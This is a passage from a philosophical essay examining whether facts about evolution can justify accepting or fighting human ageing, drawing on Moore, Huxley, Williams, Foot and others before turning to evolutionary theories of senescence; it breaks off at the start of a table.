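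Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, raises a stranger objection to an earlier version of Russell's theorem. He argues that whatever is strictly necessary is also obligatory. This holds in the standard model, because what is true in every possible world is true in the ideal ones. Russell's exception allows for this as well. But nobody could break such an obligation, so if ageing were strictly necessary, there would be no point in telling people to accept it. People make the argument from evolution because they think somebody might avoid ageing.

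Pigden rejects the inference some people draw from Hume's gap, that moral claims are only opinions and neither side in the debate over ageing could be right. We can't deduce the future from the past, but we don't conclude that there are no truths about the future. Similarly, there may be truths about our duties even though biology alone can't prove them.

### Moore's open question

Moore's objection concerns what "good" means. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he compares goodness with the colour yellow. Physicists can tell us what kind of light makes us see yellow, but we don't mean light vibrations by the word. Likewise, all good things may share some other property, such as being pleasant, and ethics should try to find out which. Moore gave the name "naturalistic fallacy" to the mistake of thinking that this other property is what goodness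 is.

He supports the charge with the open question argument. Whatever definition of "good" someone proposes, we can still sensibly ask whether the thing it describes is good. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* explains, if "good" meant "pleasant", then "Pleasure is good" would mean only "Pleasure is pleasure", but someone who calls pleasure good obviously means more than that.

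The fallacy's name has misled people, because Moore also accused philosophers of it when they defined goodness by reference to a reality beyond the natural world. He wrote that he did not care about the name. Prior reports in *The Naturalistic Fallacy* that Moore later dismissed his own explanation of "natural" as "utterly silly and preposterous".

Moore's main evolutionary target was Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who tried to base ethics on evolution. In *Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore describes how Spencer argues at length that peaceful, cooperative conduct is more evolved, then concludes that such conduct has therefore gained "ethical sanction". Moore replies that "more evolved" and "better" are different claims, and that Spencer has offered evidence only for the first. He concedes that Spencer isn't the clearest example of this mistake,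 since elsewhere Spencer seems to value evolution only as a guide to what gives most pleasure.

Moore also explains why the confusion is tempting. People hear "survival of the fittest" as the survival of the best, but Darwin's theory concerns only "the survival of the fittest to survive". If the earth gradually cooled, a species we think far inferior to ourselves might outlive us, and the theory would explain that outcome equally well. People also imagine evolution as a law of nature that pushes life upwards. Moore answers that natural selection is a law, but the rise from lower to higher forms happened under particular conditions, and under others the same law could bring decline or extinction. Appeals to "millions of years of evolution" in the debate over ageing draw on the same reverence for evolution, but the fact that a process has run for a very long time doesn't show that it ought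 to continue.

In the argument about ageing, Moore's objection applies to one defence of step 2, which is to make it true by definition. Suppose somebody insists that a good human life simply *means* one that follows its evolved course. We can still ask whether that course was good for a woman who grew frail and died at the usual age. If the definition were correct, this question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. It plainly isn't pointless, so step 2 needs a reason as well as a definition. Neither Callahan nor the President's Council on Bioethics defines "good" in this way. Callahan points to nature's track record, and the Council describes what it values in the life cycle. Moore's argument therefore doesn't apply to either of them, although critics may still accuse them of his fallacy.

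### Is it a fallacy at all?

In a 1939 article in *Mind*, William Frankena doubted that Moore had identified a fallacy. Treating goodness and pleasantness as one property is a mistake only if they are two. Someone who says they are one may be wrong, but calling the view a fallacy assumes the point in dispute. On Frankena's account, Moore would first have to show that goodness can't be defined, and the accusation would then add nothing. A critic of the argument from evolution therefore can't refute a definition of goodness just by naming Moore's fallacy.

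Moore meant the open question argument to show that goodness cannot be defined in natural terms, but it assumes that a correct definition would be obvious to anyone who understood the words, and some correct definitions may be surprising. Moore considered the suggestion that to be good is to be what we desire to desire, and rejected it because we can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire something. Pigden recalls in *Desiring to Desire* that when the philosopher David Lewis presented a theory of this kind in 1989, he joked, "I am the person Moore warned you against." Lewis did not think the open question argument settled the matter.

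A more far-reaching reply doesn't try to define "good". Water is H2O, but that isn't what the word "water" means. People used the word for thousands of years without knowing any chemistry, and they could sensibly have asked whether water was H2O. The question was open, yet water and H2O were the same stuff all along. Goodness might likewise be identical with some natural property, even though nobody could discover this by thinking about the word "good". Pigden calls this possibility a "synthetic identity" between goodness and its natural counterpart. He thinks it defeats Moore's argument that, because we can't define "good", goodness is a property outside the natural world.

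I think this reply succeeds against Moore's inference, but it gives little help to someone who wants to preserve ageing.

Chemists needed evidence to establish that water is H2O, and anyone who identifies goodness with what natural selection has produced needs evidence too. That evidence is poor, since a drone bee that dies while mating has succeeded in evolutionary terms, but nobody would call its death good for the drone. The identity would also have to enter the argument as a premise. Pigden points out that a statement equating goodness with a natural property may itself count as a moral claim. If it does, an argument that uses it as a bridge premise has not derived a moral conclusion from biology alone.

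### Good because natural

The appeal to nature is the cruder objection, and probably the one that most often fits what people say about ageing. *Addressing Naturalistic Objections to Extending Healthy Human Life Spans*, a 2017 post on the advocacy site Fight Aging!, summarises opponents' reasoning as "aging is natural, what is natural is good", and so we shouldn't tamper with it. Unlike the bare step from "is" to "ought", this reasoning includes an explicit premise linking the two. But the premise is false, or at least nobody can find a meaning of "natural" that makes it both true and useful.

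Moore considered several meanings of "natural." If the word covers everything that happens in the world, then disease is as natural as health, and we can't decide whether to want something by asking whether it is natural. Curry makes the same point about the universe as a whole. If all its possible states are equally natural, naturalness can't be a test of anything.

Moore argues that what is natural, in the sense of normal, need not be good. The excellence of Socrates and Shakespeare was abnormal, and what is abnormal is often better than what is normal. He granted that health is good, but thought it "always an open question whether anything that is natural is good". Ageing is normal, but so is dying well short of 122, the age Jeanne Calment reached, and few people would say her life was worse because she lived that long.

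Or perhaps people mean that nature shows us the simple life we really need, and that we can't improve on it. Moore answers that an act can be necessary for staying alive without being admirable, and that its necessity gives us no reason to stop there if we can do better. He quotes an ancient dialogue, once credited to the satirist Lucian, in which one speaker mocks another for holding up wild animals as models, saying that lions do not love, but neither do they philosophise.

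The remaining sense of "natural" is "untouched by human skill". Fight Aging! points out that handwashing, medicines and surgery all intervene to lengthen life. Most people who object to treating ageing accept these, but that doesn't refute the rare person who would refuse them all. To answer that person, we have to explain why relieving illness matters more than leaving the body alone, which isn't hard.

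The charge of appealing to nature is therefore an objection to step 2 itself, when the only support for that step is that evolved things are natural. Even if ageing were good, the conclusion would still not follow, because we often improve or replace good things, as when a sound old bridge is replaced with a better, wider one.

### What remains for evolution to do

Curry recommends responding to any allegation of the naturalistic fallacy by asking "Which one?" and insisting on hearing the argument behind it. This is useful advice, even though Curry's reading of Moore is doubtful. Curry takes Moore to have thought of goodness as subjective, but Moore denied that good was a feeling and called it a property of certain natural objects.

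Curry's best example of misuse concerns the biologist E. O. Wilson, who argued that because our genes come from a common pool and will return to it, we ought not to do anything that imperils the human gene pool. The philosopher Peter Singer pointed out that Wilson had neither stated nor defended the value premise he needed, that we ought not to imperil the long-term survival of our genes. Curry agrees. But Singer also asserted that science could never discover ethical premises in our biological nature, and Curry replies that this doesn't follow, because a gap in Wilson's argument doesn't show that every argument connecting biology with ethics must fail.

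The objection also does not show that Wilson's conclusion was false. "People shouldn't smoke because smoking is unnatural" is a bad argument, but people still shouldn't smoke. Similarly, leaving ageing alone might be right for reasons unrelated to evolution.

Facts about evolution can also be perfectly respectable premises. Suppose biologists find that a mechanism which damages old people's joints also protects them from infection, and that this protection explains why selection favoured it. A doctor might argue as follows:

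1. The drug would switch off a mechanism that protects patients from serious infection.
2. We ought not to give patients a drug whose likely harms outweigh its benefits.
3. In these patients, the infections would outweigh the relief.
4. Therefore we ought not to give them the drug.

The evolutionary history helped the doctor find the first premise. But the "ought" comes from the second premise, which hardly anyone disputes. The doctor would need trials to establish the third. If trials showed that infections were rare, the objection would disappear, and the drug's interference with an evolved mechanism would not be a further reason to withhold it.

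Moore allowed evolution a role much like this. He accepted that it is no fallacy to believe that evolution has brought progress, or that more evolved things tend to be better. But to check either belief, we would first have to know what is better, and then we would hardly need evolution to guide us. He thought evolutionary theory could most plausibly help us learn what we can achieve and how, a role he called "humble" and "ancillary".

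A defender of step 2 may try to support it with more facts, such as that our life span has lasted for many thousands of generations and that the species has done well. But to get from these facts to step 2, we would need to assume that we ought to preserve arrangements that have lasted and gone well. This is a new bridge premise, and someone can ask for a reason to accept it too. However many facts the defender adds, the argument must eventually rest on a claim about what matters.

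Everybody's moral arguments rest on premises that can't be proved from neutral facts, so it would be unfair to demand that opponents of life extension prove their bridge premise that way. Curry quotes a passage in which Hume asks a man why he exercises. The man wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can give no further reason for hating pain. We can test a bridge premise as we test any moral principle, by seeing what it implies in other cases, whether it explains judgements that we are confident about, and whether some other principle explains them better. "Pain is bad for the person who feels it" does very well by these tests. "We ought to respect what evolution has produced" does badly, because it counts against contraception and the treatment of inherited disease, and concern for patients already explains the cases where it seems right, such as caution about a risky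 drug.

### The same test for life extension

Supporters of life extension sometimes argue that we should extend life because wanting to live is natural. This argument has the same defect as the one it opposes. The fact that evolution gave us a desire to go on living implies nothing about what we ought to do unless we also assume that we ought to satisfy the desires evolution gave us, and that assumption is false. Curry mentions the claim that it is acceptable for men to be promiscuous because they are naturally more promiscuous than women. The appeal to a natural desire to live is no better a defence of longevity research than this claim is of male promiscuity.

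Moore's objection also applies to anyone who makes longer life good by definition. Moore found in Spencer the idea that the goal is "Quantity of life, measured in breadth as well as in length", which a longevity campaigner could easily adopt. But Kass and Callahan's question of whether a longer life would be a good one remains open and deserves an answer.

Supporters can easily repair the argument by dropping the word "natural". A woman of 80 wants to go on living, a safe treatment would help her do so, and we have good reason to help people get what they deeply want when it doesn't harm others. Her desire matters because it is hers, wherever it came from, and it would matter as much if it were eccentric. Moore remarks that life may be worth living only because it lets us study metaphysics. Someone who wanted another thirty years for that purpose would have as strong a claim to the treatment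 as someone with a more ordinary love of life.

Fight Aging! also argues that the whole point of medicine is to defeat the natural causes of pain, debility and death. This roughly describes what doctors do, though much of their work is caring for people they can't cure. But a description of medicine can't establish that doctors ought to treat ageing, any more than a description of evolution can establish that they ought not to. The post also claims that treatments for ageing would be no more unnatural than existing medicines. This is a fair reply to someone who rejects the treatments for being unnatural, but it gives nobody else a reason to want them.

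Success in the laboratory doesn't show that we should treat ageing either, because "we should" doesn't follow from "we can", just as it doesn't follow from "it evolved". Gems's case for treating ageing avoids both errors where it combines a factual premise about delaying disease with a moral one about relieving suffering. Critics can dispute the factual premise by doubting the biology, or the moral one by arguing that the succession of generations matters more.

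## Can evolution ground norms after all?

The principle that we ought to respect what evolution has produced would be more attractive if evolution could supply norms, or standards for what is good or what someone ought to do. Several biologists and philosophers have tried to show that it can, but they all have to account for traits that help animals reproduce and that we would condemn in people.

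The langur, an Asian monkey, is a hard case. The evolutionary biologist George C. Williams (1988) describes it in *Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective*, drawing on Sarah Hrdy's fieldwork. Langurs often live in groups of related females with their young and one dominant male. A rival who drives him out may try to kill the infants that are still nursing. Nursing can stop a mother from ovulating, so the new male can father young sooner if her infant dies. She may fight him, sometimes with help from the infant's grandmother or aunts, but if he succeeds she soon mates with him. Her own genes benefit if her son does the same in another group.

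Suppose men had inherited an inclination to kill their stepchildren, and that it had helped their ancestors leave more descendants. A man who killed his stepchild would still do something terrible, and anyone who derives norms from evolution needs to explain why.

### Spencer's upward path

Herbert Spencer believed that evolution was moving towards perfection. According to the encyclopedia article *Evolutionary Ethics*, he expected human societies to become so cooperative that they would live in perpetual peace. His bridge premise was, roughly, that more evolved conduct is better, so he could condemn the killing of stepchildren as a leftover from a cruder stage.

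But nothing in natural selection pushes langurs towards gentleness. Selection will keep favouring infanticide as long as it leaves a male with more descendants. Moore's objection applies as well. Spencer's standard does not favour ageing either, since he measured life partly by its length.

Other people drew very different lessons from evolution. Ruse (1986) recounts that growing numbers turned from the Bible to evolution for moral guidance, and the result became known as social Darwinism. Marks (2012) gives some examples in *Evolutionary ideologies*. William Graham Sumner, a political scientist at Yale, used evolutionary theory to defend the power of the rich over the poor. In 1911 the Oxford palaeontologist William Sollas wrote of a "duty which every race owes to itself" to build up its strength, and warned that natural selection would punish any race that failed to do so. Karl Pearson,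 a leading authority on evolution, said he did not want brutal killing, but he took satisfaction in white settlers replacing the native peoples of America and Australia.

Marks worries mainly about authority, since these were respected scientists whom policymakers could consult in good faith. Their conclusions don't refute every attempt to connect evolution with ethics, because people can misuse a sound principle. But Spencer found perpetual peace in evolution and Sollas found a struggle between races, so "follow evolution" isn't a definite instruction until somebody decides which part of evolution to follow.

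### Opposing the process

T. H. Huxley, a biologist who had long championed Darwin's theory, rejected this way of arguing in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. He accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but pointed out that immoral feelings had too, so that "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". An evolutionary origin supports both kinds of feeling equally, so we can't use it to decide which to act on. Among langurs, for example, selection produced both the male's urge to kill the infant and the mother's urge to defend it.

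Ten years before Moore, Huxley warned that the "fittest" need not be the best, using a similar example of a cooling climate. He contrasted the struggle for existence, part of what he called the "cosmic process", with an ethical process that restrains it through law and custom and aims at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". He argued that social progress depends on combating the cosmic process.

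Huxley began the lecture with a bean that grows into a plant and starts to crumble as soon as it is complete, and he saw the same pattern in the ages of human life. In a note he added that the cycle isn't exact, because part of the germ becomes the body, which dies, while another part continues in the offspring, much as a strawberry runner keeps growing while it produces separate plants.

A campaigner against ageing could easily cite Huxley, who saw no limit to how far human intelligence might change the conditions of existence. However, he also told his audience to give up the idea that escaping pain and sorrow is the proper object of life. He thought the natural cycle of growth and decay has no moral authority, but he would still have to ask whether longer lives would help people or weaken the society they depend on.

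The lecture surprised some of its readers. Seth, in *Man's Place in the Cosmos*, an article of the same year, remarked that such a conclusion from the prophet of evolution had the air of a recantation. Williams uses the example of the hand to explain how evolution could produce a moral sense that requires us to fight evolution. We can turn doorknobs partly because selection once favoured ancestors who swung well through trees. Similarly, he thinks, abilities that evolved for favouring relatives and striking selfish bargains can serve a concern for strangers. There is no contradiction in using an evolved ability for a purpose that selection never favoured.

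Williams went further than Huxley, proposing that "what is, in the biological world, normally ought not". Huxley had called nature morally indifferent, which Williams thought a better description of lightning than of a rattlesnake, whose weapons exist to produce victims. He was judging natural selection rather than the snake, and he judged it by what it systematically produces, as pacifists judge war. He cited a colony of ground squirrels in which other ground squirrels killed about 8 per cent of the young, and a colony of prairie dogs in which nearly half the litters suffered infanticide. Selection also limits devotion to family according to kinship. Other things being equal, it would favour a woman's risking her life to save her father if her chance of dying was below a half, but for a nephew the limit would be a quarter.

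This is a reasonable moral judgement about what selection does to animals, but "normally ought not" is no better a rule for judging particular traits than the one it reverses. Selection also produced the langur mother's defence of her infant and the heart that keeps her alive. The fact that ageing evolved is therefore as weak a reason to defeat it as to accept it.

Williams's narrower point, that nobody has any reason to care about the long-term spread of their own genes, is more useful here. A woman's combination of genes matters to her because it helps make her who she is, but that gives her no reason to care about each gene's average success over many generations. People already override the effects of their genes when they dye their hair or have their tonsils out. The success of a gene that helps the young reproduce but harms the old therefore gives a 70-year-old patient no reason to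 put up with the illness it causes.

In *Comments on George Williams's Essay on Morality and Nature*, Hrdy (1988) agreed that rebelling against our genes was heroic but thought it close to impossible. She doubted that anyone could devise a widely acceptable moral system that wasn't constrained in some way by our history of selfishness and favouring kin. She may be right. A morality that required parents to treat their own children like strangers would probably fail. But a limit on what people can manage doesn't give them a duty to follow whatever inclinations selection left them with.

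### Morality without an objective ground

In 1975, the biologist E. O. Wilson suggested that the time had perhaps come to take ethics temporarily out of philosophers' hands and have it "biologicized" (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Evolutionary Ethics*). In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986), Ruse and Wilson hoped to escape the sharp distinction between "is" and "ought".

1. Selection favoured genes that produce "epigenetic rules", inherited biases in mental development that make some choices come more easily than others.
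2. Some of these biases make certain acts feel right and others feel wrong.
3. Societies turn these feelings into moral codes through experience, agreement and sanctions.
4. The feelings seem to report objective moral requirements, but we would have them even if no such requirements existed.

Ruse and Wilson's best evidence for inherited biases comes from colour. When speakers of twenty languages placed their colour words on a chart of the spectrum, the words fell mostly into four clusters. In another experiment, Dani volunteers in New Guinea learned invented colour words about twice as fast when the words matched those clusters. For morality, Ruse and Wilson's main example is incest avoidance. Children who grow up in close contact before about age six seldom form strong sexual bonds with each other later. This protects brothers and sisters from having children with a high risk of genetic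 disease, and Ruse and Wilson think societies then reinforce the inhibition with taboos.

If this is correct, it explains why people disapprove of incest, but it doesn't supply a bridge premise. Ruse and Wilson deny that there are any objective moral premises outside human nature. *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics* (Ruse 2009) takes as its motto their earlier statement that ethics is "an illusion put in place by natural selection". Whether such an explanation debunks our moral beliefs is a separate question. A defender of ageing needs a reason to obey evolved feelings, and an account of how we came to have them doesn't provide one.

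The inhibition about incest also affects unrelated children who grow up together, as happened in Israeli kibbutzim. Two such people would do nothing wrong by marrying, even if the idea made them uncomfortable. We can tell that the feeling is misplaced in their case because we judge it by something else, such as the harm that incest can do to children and families.

Ruse and Wilson can condemn the murderous stepfather because he violates rules that humans share. But they also imagine an intelligent species that sincerely regards cannibalism and the killing of parents as moral, and they hold that no standard outside a species could show that the species is mistaken. By the same reasoning, if humans had evolved to approve of killing stepchildren, nothing further would make the killing wrong. Ruse and Wilson accept this consequence, but it will be hard to accept for anyone who thinks the child's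 suffering would count against the act whatever the killers had evolved to feel.

Ruse and Wilson's theory offers little guidance on ageing. Inherited biases may help explain why people fear death, and perhaps why they mourn a woman of 86 less bitterly than a baby, but these feelings support different views of life extension. Ruse and Wilson expect human cultures to converge on similar moral codes because people share the same biases, but Callahan and de Grey presumably share them too and reached opposite conclusions about growing old.

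### Deriving an "ought" from altruism

Robert Richards, a historian and philosopher of science at the University of Chicago, claims more than Ruse and Wilson do. In *Justification Through Biological Faith*, a 1986 reply to his critics, he argues that facts about evolution can justify moral conclusions. He asks readers to grant that two forms of selection have made us care about our community. Kin selection favours helping relatives, who share many of our genes, and group selection favours groups whose members help one another. He doesn't try to prove this history, only to show what would follow if it were true.

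1. Human beings have evolved to reason by the rule: from "this action enhances the community good", conclude "I ought to do it".
2. Trying to save this child would enhance the community good.
3. Therefore I ought to try to save this child.

Richards says that this commits no fallacy, because the rule permits the step from the fact to the "ought". But the rule itself introduces the value. As a biological claim, line 1 describes only how people *do* reason, and the conclusion is justified only if they are right to reason that way. The rule has the same effect as the premise "we ought to do what enhances the community good", so it needs to be defended too. If men had evolved to reason from "this infant is another man's" to "I ought to kill it", they could give an argument of exactly the same form.

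Richards has another argument for people who dispute the rule. He says we have evolved to be moral creatures who act altruistically, so we ought to heed the community's welfare. This assumes that something that is *fundamentally* of a certain kind ought to act as that kind does. This time the word "fundamentally" introduces the value. The philosopher Alan Gewirth had objected that evolution can account for immoral acts too, and Richards admits that selection has also given us murderous impulses. He replies that altruistic and murderous motives have different evolutionary causes, which may be true but doesn't show which motive is fundamental. Richards singles out altruism because it aims at the welfare of others. That is a good moral reason for preferring it, and it would be just as good if altruism had no evolutionary history.

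The choice is harder to avoid if our evolved nature is flexible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* describes Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell's view that people have inherited both tribal and inclusive dispositions. Signs of threat from outsiders bring out the tribal ones, and safer conditions allow the inclusive ones to develop. If they are right, people have to decide which conditions to create, and knowing that both dispositions evolved would not help them decide.

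Richards compares moral rules with rules of logic, which he thinks we also justify by appealing to what we recognise as sound. He has a point, since every justification has to stop somewhere. He also cites a study of psychologists, biologists and physicists with no training in logic, in which 11 per cent failed to recognise that "if A, then B" and "A" imply "B", and almost 60 per cent failed to recognise that "if A, then B" and "not B" imply "not A". He argues from these figures that people need teaching before they can recognise the rules they tend to follow. But these inferences are valid however many scientists miss them, so the standard their teachers apply can't simply be what human minds are inclined to accept.

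Richards's theory also judges people by their motives. On his account, an Inca priest who sacrificed a girl every year acted morally because he meant to benefit the community. A stepfather who killed a child out of jealousy would fail this test, but one who sincerely believed the killing would help the community would seem to pass. Richards could answer that reason and experience would in time correct the belief, as they did with human sacrifice. Even so, he would have to count the stepfather's motive for killing a child as moral, which is hard to accept.

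Even if Richards's derivation worked, it would show that we ought to promote the community's welfare, not that we ought to respect whatever evolution has produced. Opponents of life extension think an ageless population would harm the community, while supporters think treating ageing would benefit it. His principle about what is "fundamental" looks more useful to an opponent, who could argue that humans are fundamentally creatures that age and so ought to age. But humans also catch infections, and nobody infers that they ought to. The opponent would have to explain what is good about ageing to justify treating the two cases differently.

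### What a heart is for

Biology does seem to contain one kind of "ought". A heart valve that lets blood leak backwards is defective, regardless of anyone's opinion, because it fails to do what heart valves are for. If that is an objective fact about the body, there may be similar facts about how a whole human life should go, including how it should end.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Biology and Appeals to Natural Teleology in Ethics*, the philosopher William FitzPatrick accepts that organs have functions. Darwin's theory removed purpose from the process of evolution, but we can still say that hearts are for pumping blood. The difficulty is distinguishing a function from a useful accident. The noise a heart makes helps doctors with their diagnoses, but making a noise isn't what a heart is for. Many philosophers distinguish the two by looking at history. Pumping,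 unlike the noise, helped to explain why selection favoured hearts.

On this account, ageing has a function only if selection favoured it for something it does. If ageing is a by-product, as most biologists think, it has no more function than the sound a heart makes, and a person who didn't age would lack nothing that a body is supposed to have. The appeal to function would then tend to support treatment, since an 85-year-old heart that no longer pumps properly is not performing its function.

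A defender of ageing might reply that selection shaped hearts to last only for an ordinary life span, so a worn-out heart has done all it was supposed to do. But on that view there is no norm for how a heart should work at 85. The patient would still be short of breath, so the doctor would still have a reason to help.

Suppose that ageing does have a function. Perhaps decline spread because old animals that died left more food for their young relatives. A person who stayed vigorous at 90 would then be malfunctioning in the biologist's sense. FitzPatrick explains why this wouldn't matter morally. Selection favours traits for their effect on fitness, so functions are ultimately directed at passing on genes, even when they also benefit the animal. Ethics is concerned with other things, such as whether people's lives go well. Infanticide by male langurs has a function in this sense. If men had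 the same trait, a stepfather who felt no urge to kill his stepchildren would be malfunctioning, but we would be very glad he lacked the urge.

FitzPatrick adds that if a benevolent designer had made us with our flourishing in mind, the functions of our bodies might be a guide to what is good for us. A religious believer could argue this way, but would still have to show that God intended us to age.

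### The human form of life

Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson draw norms from living things without relying on reproductive fitness. According to Bloomfield's *Naturalistic Moral Realism and Evolutionary Biology*, one of Foot's main reasons for rejecting evolutionary biology as a basis was that people can flourish without reproducing. She starts instead with statements about a species, such as "Rabbits are herbivores" and "Cats have four legs". Levy (2009) explains that she took this idea from Thompson, who calls such statements "Aristotelian categoricals". They can be true without describing every individual, so it is still true that cats have four legs when one cat loses a leg in an accident.

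1. Such statements describe how a species lives, and what the parts and activities of its members contribute to that life.
2. An individual that lacks something this life requires is defective in that respect.
3. Human life requires certain ways of choosing and acting.
4. A person who lacks them therefore has a natural defect, and moral vice is a defect of this kind in the will.

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot points out that we are no worse for being unable to dive as gannets do, because our way of life doesn't need it. But human parents, like lionesses, are defective, she argues, if they don't teach their young how to survive.

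"A male langur that takes over a group kills the unweaned infants" sounds like the statement about rabbits, so a male who spared them might count as defective. Foot could accept this, because langurs aren't moral agents, but it would be harder to accept if men typically did the same. Jordan discusses a dilemma that Scott Woodcock raised for Foot: either natural norms lead to morally objectionable results, or she relies on some other standard to avoid them. Jordan concedes that Foot ends up with a standard that goes beyond what is typical in nature, but denies that this is a fatal weakness.

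Foot's best reply is that human beings live by practical reason, the ability to act on reasons. A man who can see that he would be killing a helpless child, and does it anyway, fails at something central to human life, however many other men do the same. This is the right reason to condemn the stepfather, because it rests on what he does to the child. Millum (2006) concludes that judgements of natural goodness and moral goodness differ in type, and prefers the evolutionary account of function wherever it conflicts with Foot's and Thompson's.

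Applied to ageing, this theory offers the most promising defence of the natural order. "Human beings grow old" is surely true of our species, but so is "human beings get wrinkles", and not every typical feature sets a standard. Foot counts only those that play a part in a creature's life. A supporter of Kass could say that old age does play a part, because grandparents pass on what they know and then make way for the young.

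However, having lived a long time is different from having a failing body. A grandmother's memories and her place in the family come from the years she has lived, not from her arthritis. Making way is the harder case, since an old person in perfect health may not want to. But people do retire and hand over farms, firms and offices while they are still well. Other facts about our species also support treatment. Human beings look after their sick and use knowledge to protect themselves from things that once killed them. Medicine belongs to the human form of life as much as ageing does, so we can't decide between them just by describing that form of life.

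FitzPatrick raises a related objection. Foot needs a way to tell the features that matter to a life from those that merely accompany it, and FitzPatrick thinks only the history of selection can do this without being arbitrary. That would bring Foot's account back to the spread of genes. Parisa Moosavi, one of Foot's defenders on this point, proposes an account of function based on the organism's flourishing, but allows that biology can't fill in the details of what flourishing means for human beings. Anyone who holds that a good life includes decline would therefore have to argue for that view on other grounds.

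Judging a specimen is also different from giving a person a reason to act. A botanist may say that an oak ought to have deep roots, but the oak has no decision to make. *Why Should I?*, an article about Foot's answer to moral sceptics, asks whether this "ought" is the same as the one in "I ought to do this". Levy argues that natural goodness can't serve as a foundation for practical rationality. Suppose a doctor offers a healthy woman of 70 a safe drug that would slow her ageing, and a friend objects that human beings normally decline at her age. She can agree that they do and still wonder why she should refuse the drug.

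Foot would say that acting on good reasons is part of living well as a human being. But then the friend has to give the woman a good reason. In Foot's example of the parents, the reason is obvious, because children who never learn to look after themselves may die. The friend would have to find somebody who similarly needs the woman to decline. The most likely candidates are the younger people waiting for her job or her house, but she could give up either without becoming ill.

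## Did evolution select for ageing?

The appeal to natural function works only if selection favoured ageing for something it does, and many people assume it did. Callahan's remark that nature "arranged" for us to grow old belongs to a tradition that goes back at least to the German biologist August Weismann. *Ageing and the Goal of Evolution*, by the philosopher of science Garson, quotes at length from an 1881 lecture in which Weismann argued that an individual's work is to produce enough young to replace those that die. After that it "ceases to be of any value to the species" and may die. Weismann admitted that talk of life's purpose was only a figure of speech, but he relied on it throughout.

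Eric Lander, the founding director of the Broad Institute, a genetics research centre, gave a modern version of the argument that evolution selected for ageing in a Reddit question-and-answer session. He doubted that immortality was possible, because he thought evolution had "installed" many mechanisms that kill off the old and so leave room for the young. He also doubted that it was desirable, since much human progress depends on new people with new ideas. Most evolutionary biologists would reject his claim about evolution, but his worry about stagnation doesn't depend on it.

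### Dying for the good of the species

If every animal in a population died at 15 and left its food to the young, a mutation that let one animal live and breed until 20 would spread. That animal would leave more offspring than its neighbours, and those offspring would eat the food that the neighbours left by dying at 15. This would happen even if the whole population ended up hungrier. The food left by early deaths benefits everybody, including the descendants of animals that live longer, so selection among individuals works against dying early.

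Three decades before he condemned natural selection on moral grounds, Williams (1957), in *Pleiotropy, Natural Selection, and the Evolution of Senescence*, concluded that selection should ordinarily lengthen life. He also objected that Weismann treated ageing as mechanical wear, although living bodies constantly replace their own material. He added that decades of research had found no death mechanism, and that wild animals seemed hardly ever to live long enough to need one. This last objection has weakened. Kowald and Kirkwood (2016), in *Can aging be programmed?*, share Williams's conclusion but accept that field studies have now found ageing in wild populations of many species. They also repeat the British biologist Peter Medawar's objection that Weismann's argument is circular, because it explains ageing as a way to remove worn-out individuals and so assumes that individuals have already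 worn out.

Selection between groups could in principle favour early death, but only if groups of long-lived animals starved or died out faster than long-lived mutants spread inside the other groups. This depends on how large and isolated the groups are and how strong each kind of selection is. A few long-lived migrants can undo the effect, which is why most biologists think group selection is usually much weaker than selection within groups.

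Evolution might also favour death if the vacant space went to close relatives, who carry many of the same genes. The biologist Justin Travis tested this in a computer simulation in which a newborn relative could take a dead individual's place. A fixed age of death evolved, but only when fertility already fell with age. Travis acknowledged that the model therefore can't explain how ageing began.

Selection through relatives can also lengthen life. The anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, who studied societies in Tanzania where grandmothers do much to feed and raise grandchildren, argues that selection shaped menopause so that women would turn from bearing children to helping with grandchildren. Garson cites later studies of families in Quebec and Finland in which mothers who had their own mothers' help were more successful in evolutionary terms. This grandmother hypothesis is the best scientific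 support for Kass's guess that selection set the human life span to suit the raising of children, but it only explains why women live so long after their last birth. It gives no function to the frailty that follows, which makes a grandmother less useful.

### How selection weakens with age

In the 1940s and early 1950s, Medawar argued that ageing can persist even if selection opposes it, because that opposition weakens as animals get older. A predator, an infection or a harsh winter would eventually kill even an animal that never aged. Fewer individuals are therefore alive at each later age, so a gene that causes harm late in life affects fewer of its carriers, and most of those have already passed it on.

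In 1966 the British biologist William Hamilton gave this idea an exact form. In a population of constant size, his measure of how strongly selection acts against dying at a given age depends on a simple fraction:

*S(a) = births a newborn can expect to have after age a ÷ births it can expect over its whole life*

Both figures allow for the chance of dying first. (Hamilton also divided by the average age of parents, which changes the units but not the pattern.) The fraction is 1 before an animal starts to breed and 0 after its last birth. In between it can only fall, because each breeding season leaves fewer births still to come. Hamilton therefore thought that selection would weaken with age even in a species whose members became more fertile as they grew older.

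Suppose an animal starts breeding at 1, has the same number of births every year and never ages, and 80 per cent of these animals survive each year. The share of lifetime births that come after a given age is 0.8 raised to the power of that age, which is 33 per cent after age 5, 3.5 per cent after 15 and about 0.1 per cent after 30. Selection would barely act against a mutation that killed its carriers at 30, even though animals without it are as healthy and fertile at 30 as at 1.

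### Three explanations of ageing

Medawar proposed that harmful mutations with late effects pile up, an idea known as mutation accumulation. New mutations keep appearing and selection keeps removing them, and the two processes balance when the frequency of a harmful dominant gene is roughly μ/s, where μ is the mutation rate and s is the reproductive disadvantage the mutation causes. If a mutation arises once in 100,000 gene copies and kills before breeding, s is 1 and about one copy in 100,000 will carry it. If it kills the animals in the example at 15, s is 0.035 and about 28 copies in 100,000 will carry it. If it kills at 30, about 800 will. With many genes of this kind, most individuals that reached 30 would have something wrong with them.

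Williams thought that some of the genes that cause harm late in life also have benefits earlier, which is called antagonistic pleiotropy. A gene that helps bones to harden in a growing child might later harden the arteries. He weighed each effect by multiplying its size by the share of reproduction it affects, so a small benefit in youth can outweigh a severe harm in old age.

Suppose a gene in the same animals adds 10 per cent to births at ages 1 to 5 but kills its carriers at 15, after that year's births. Whether the gene spreads depends on how dangerous the animals' lives are.

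| Yearly survival | Share of births at ages 1–5 | Gain | Loss (births after 15) | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
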